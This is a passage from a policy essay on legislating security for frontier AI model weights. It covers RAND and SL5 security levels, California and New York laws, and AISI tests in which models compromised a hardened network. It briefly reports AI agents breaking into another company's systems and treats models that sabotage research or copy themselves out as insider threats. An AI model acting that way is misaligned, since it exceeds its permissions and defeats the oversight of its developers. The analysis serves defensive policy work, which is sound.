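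The government also has knowledge that AI companies want. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about threats and giving developers access to the government's penetration testers and staff vetting. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, which would be more realistic than any test a company could buy. The agencies would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and logins like those an insider would have.

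Withholding such help as a punishment would be self-defeating. The developer with the worst security most needs to hear that foreign spies are inside its network, and the public would bear much of the harm if nobody warned the developer. The government should instead attach conditions to the help. A developer that accepted the tests would have a set date by which to fix the most serious flaws they found.

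Legal protection may suit rich companies better than subsidies. S. 3315 would give hospitals more lenient treatment under HIPAA if they adopt recognized security practices. Congress could similarly limit the damages an AI developer owes after a theft if the developer had met a published standard, and leave it fully liable otherwise. This would cost the government almost nothing, and developers that had not met the standard would owe more when a theft caused more harm. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for developers' other duties.

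But a shield is valuable only to a company that expects to lose lawsuits. If a foreign government stole a model, the victims of a later cyberattack would have to prove that the attackers had used it, and the evidence would be on computers abroad. Courts might also hesitate to blame a developer for a hostile state's crime. If developers think they would win such cases, they will not spend billions of dollars on security to qualify for protection. Congress would first have to make them clearly liable for harm done with stolen weights. Developers would probably fight that liability much harder than they would fight a security standard.

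## Could an AI security mandate be written, checked and enforced in time?

Congress could probably impose a basic security mandate on frontier AI developers within a year or two, because the practices exist and the leading companies appear to follow many of them. It could not quickly require defenses against the most capable foreign governments, because nobody has finished designing them. Following the hospital schedule would delay both requirements by almost five years, which is too long given how fast AI is now improving.

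### Levels that depend on the attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out RAND's five security levels in 2024, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

- **Level 1:** amateurs
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
- **Level 5:** the same agencies' top-priority operations

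The RAND team identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.)

Defining levels this way makes a law harder to write, because a company can fall from Level 3 to Level 2 without changing anything if AI makes ordinary criminals more capable. HHS avoided this problem by listing safeguards, such as multifactor authentication, which are easy to check but go out of date. A law that names an attacker stays current, but someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards would stop that attacker.

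No leading developer appears to have said publicly which level it meets. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, made the same point and could offer only a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3 in 2026. That may be too high, since the article also describes an April 2026 breach in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company at Level 3 should be able to control what its contractors' accounts can access.

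### The first draft of a Level 5 standard

The most detailed work on the highest security level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026 the group published a preliminary standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

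Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The model weights would sit there in "weight enclaves," each in a single building and running only software that the developer had tested and signed. Two people would have to approve critical operations. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would slow a thief who had got past every other defense. For example, if a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the link out carried at most 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, giving the developer that long to notice.

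Much of this takes years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues write that current AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and that chipmakers need years to add them. Developers also have to construct special buildings. The group has not settled whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough without the government's help. It wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

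The draft suits a model that a company uses internally better than one it sells, because a model that answers customers over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connections. The draft's main case is a developer whose AI is close to doing all of the developer's research, because that developer might never sell its most valuable model.

A standard for weights also leaves out the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting it. Some of it can leak in a short conversation, which no limit on a data link would prevent.

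The US government does not appear to have published a graded standard of its own. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS, proposes that agencies and companies run a small pilot to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. Congress would want to know both before making such measures compulsory.

### What the existing rules require

Developers already face several rules that mention security. None of them appears to set a level that a developer must reach.

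| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for on security | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and carry out a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework | None for declining to sign |
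| US framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown | None |

California's law puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). These developers must publish frameworks that describe, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer can therefore choose its own level of protection, as long as it describes that protection and maintains it.

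Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. That start date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes.

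The amendments also narrowed some of the incidents the law covers to those that cause actual harm. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident," but apparently only when harm results. A foreign government that copied a model and used it quietly might never trigger a report.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the security duty closely follows California's. Davis Polk, another law firm, explains that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that the attorney general can enforce the law. The higher of the two penalties listed by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, is $3 million. That is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

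The EU code is more ambitious on paper. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to the Georgetown research center CSET, the chapter is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), which independently evaluates AI models, quotes the code's definition of "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice." That could be a demanding standard for security, but experts could easily disagree about whether a company met it. The code also requires outside evaluators, with some exemptions, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But they evaluate what a model can do, not whether someone could steal it.

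The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation." It still requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered," according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

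The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, in a passage quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). But those terms are conditions on the government's access to a model, so they mainly protect the developer's property while officials examine it. Although the order rules out mandatory licensing, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for firmer oversight. The NSA's test is probably the most useful part of the framework for that purpose.

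### Would a signed statement be enough?

Attestation would be the cheapest way to check a mandate, but the person signing may sincerely believe a false statement, as an executive could have done about Change Healthcare's unprotected portal. California's legislators exempted false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. This is fair to the person signing, but a developer could then misdescribe its defenses without breaking the law.

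An AI developer could make the same mistake about its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If a regulator had asked a month earlier whether the agents could break into another company's systems, OpenAI might well have answered "No" in good faith.

The break-in also shows that a security test has to cover the developer's own models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider threat. Many defenses against spies would also hinder such a model, but the group has left defenses specific to models for a later version.

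The best recent evidence on outside attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network over five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

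OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

The test made the attackers' job easier in some ways. The institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were watching the network, as a real developer's staff would be. Still, experts had carefully designed and reviewed the network, and the models found ways in that its builders had not intended. An auditor who read only the design documents might have missed those routes too.

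The low cost is useful to regulators. At $168 a run, a developer could repeat a test of this size every week for less than $9,000 a year in model usage. Testing a real company's far larger network would cost more, but the amount would still be trivial for a company that earns billions. Automated test attacks would also reduce the shortage of auditors that led California's legislators to propose waiting until 2030. Attacks will eventually cost criminals just as little, which is another reason to test often.

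Surviving such a test would not show that a network could stop a foreign government. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. AI agents also cannot bribe a technician or walk into a data center. For Levels 4 and 5, a developer would still need human teams to attempt physical break-ins and act as insiders, and the most realistic attackers work for intelligence agencies.

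Outside testers also need the right to see what they are testing and to report what they find. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic is a useful precedent, although it concerned AI research, not security. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which a regulator relying on Anthropic's report alone would not have learned.

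Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Secrecy is easier to justify in a security test, because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves. The law could give a regulator the full results and make public only whether the company passed and whether it repaired serious flaws on time. As with hospitals, the law should penalize late repairs, not a bad first result. Companies would have to repair serious flaws within days or weeks, because an AI agent can now cross a hardened network in less than a day.

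### What five years of delay could cost

Hospitals would have had almost five years between HHS's concept paper and the first penalties. Their security needs would have changed in that time, but probably less than those of AI developers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, this conclusion is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

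At 1.9 times the old pace, five years would bring as much progress as nine and a half years did before, and a standard that would once have stayed current for five years would be out of date in less than three. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which would make five years equivalent to seven. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold for that long, and the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

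Models' hacking ability, which matters more directly for theft, has been growing even faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Two models released that spring exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

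The cost of waiting also depends on the chance that someone steals a model in the meantime. If the chance is p each year, the chance of at least one theft in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance is 10 percent, an invented but not extreme figure, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the yearly chance started at 10 percent and grew by a fifth each year as attackers improved, the five-year chance would be 56 percent.

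A mandate would reduce the chance but not eliminate it, so the next table assumes that the yearly chance falls from 10 percent to 3 percent once the mandate takes effect.

| Years before the mandate takes effect | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 percent |
| 1 | 20 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent |
| 3 | 31 percent |
| 4 | 36 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent |

Each year of delay adds 5 or 6 percentage points. This calculation treats the years as independent, but a developer that discovered a theft would probably improve its defenses, and one that missed it might lose its next model to the same intruder.

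A hospital can rebuild its computers after an attack, as Sky Lakes did, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights, because the thief can make any number of copies. The thief's advantage fades as other developers catch up. The think tank IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best ones in hacking ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though this was before the large jumps of spring 2026. A stolen model might therefore give a government a lead of less than a year over what it could have built or downloaded. That limits the damage from most thefts, but much less so if the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief could use those months to build a better one.

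### Four designs

Congress could combine money, duties and dates in at least four ways. The table compares them, using rough figures for speed and cost.

| Design | When duties would begin | Cost to the government | Would developers believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of the hospital plan | About four and a half years after the proposal | $1.3 billion at the hospital plan's scale | Partly, since they could expect officials to soften or delay it |
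| Mandate now, aid only for smaller firms | One or two years after enactment | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, if the penalties are large |
| Penalties that start when models reach a set capability | When a model crosses the threshold | Mainly the cost of testing | Yes, if officials cannot put off the finding |
| Subsidy for the highest levels only | Never, unless Congress adds a duty | Tens of billions of dollars | There would be no threat |

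Suppose the administration proposed **a direct copy of the hospital plan** in January 2027. On the same schedule, the first money would arrive in mid-2029 and the first penalties in mid-2031. One advantage of the long wait is that it roughly matches the time needed to design chips and construct buildings for Level 5. Developers might also oppose this plan less than any other mandate. But it would leave even basic safeguards optional until 2031, although the leading companies could pay for them today. These companies might also delay some purchases until the subsidy began. Hospitals had reason to expect delays after the electronic records program, and AI developers would have the same reason.

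With **a mandate now and aid only for smaller firms**, Congress could require Level 3 within 12 months of enactment, with regular attack tests. If the leading companies are already near that level, the law would mostly make them prove it and keep them from slipping back. Grants of $20 million each to ten small developers and data center operators would cost $200 million, less than a sixth of the hospital plan. Congress also would not have to rely on a later Congress to start the penalties.

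The main weakness is that Level 3 does not stop theft by foreign governments, which would probably do the most harm. California's $500 million revenue threshold for separating large firms from small ones is easy to apply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a young company could train a powerful model before it had many customers. A better rule would use a model's abilities to decide who must comply and a company's finances to decide who gets help. The same law would also have to appropriate money for the aid, or the aid could disappear as the hospital subsidies did.

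**Penalties that start when models reach a set capability** would tie security requirements to the risk the models pose. Congress would write the penalties into law at the start, and they would apply to any developer whose model passed the threshold but whose security had not reached the matching level. The deadline would come sooner if AI progress sped up and later if it slowed, without another vote. The NSA's classified test could serve as the trigger, though Congress would have to make it compulsory.

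Setting the threshold low enough is difficult. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take an expert. Suppose a model becomes dangerous if stolen once it can complete a 100-hour task, and that this length doubles every 4.7 months. A developer that needs six months to switch on its defenses would need a threshold of about 41 hours. One that needs two years, because it has not yet built anything, would need a threshold of about 3 hours. A law with a high threshold would therefore also have to require developers to prepare early, for example by choosing a site and ordering suitable hardware.

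The threshold may also come too late for models that already exist. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability on its own scale at launch in November 2026, and Constantin reports that AISI's results support that rating for GPT-6 Astra as well. If Congress set the trigger there, both models would exceed it on the first day, while the tools for Level 5 are still years away. Officials would then have to shut down the leading models or grant exceptions, and would probably do the latter. Developers could also try to avoid the trigger by running weak tests, so the government or an independent evaluator would have to do the testing.

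The fourth option, **a subsidy for the highest levels only**, would spend public money where developers have the least reason to spend their own. In Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the money would go to research and secure buildings that several companies could use. This would avoid paying rich companies for multifactor authentication they should already have. A pilot like the one IAPS proposes could also replace guesses about the cost with real figures before Congress committed tens of billions of dollars. But developers could decline to use the finished facilities if using them slowed their research, and the subsidy would do little about criminals or careless contractors in the meantime.

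Congress could combine the second and fourth designs, since they deal with different attackers. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent, with criminals and insiders accounting for 4 percentage points and foreign governments for 6. Suppose also that a Level 3 mandate lowers the yearly chance by 3 points starting in the second year, and that Level 5 facilities, if developers use them, lower it by 5 points starting in the fourth. Over five years, the mandate alone would reduce the chance of a theft from 41 to 33 percent, the facilities alone would reduce it to 34 percent, and both together would reduce it to 25 percent.

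Most of that remaining risk falls in the first three years, before the facilities open. A capability trigger could require developers to use the facilities after that, but it could not make the facilities available sooner.
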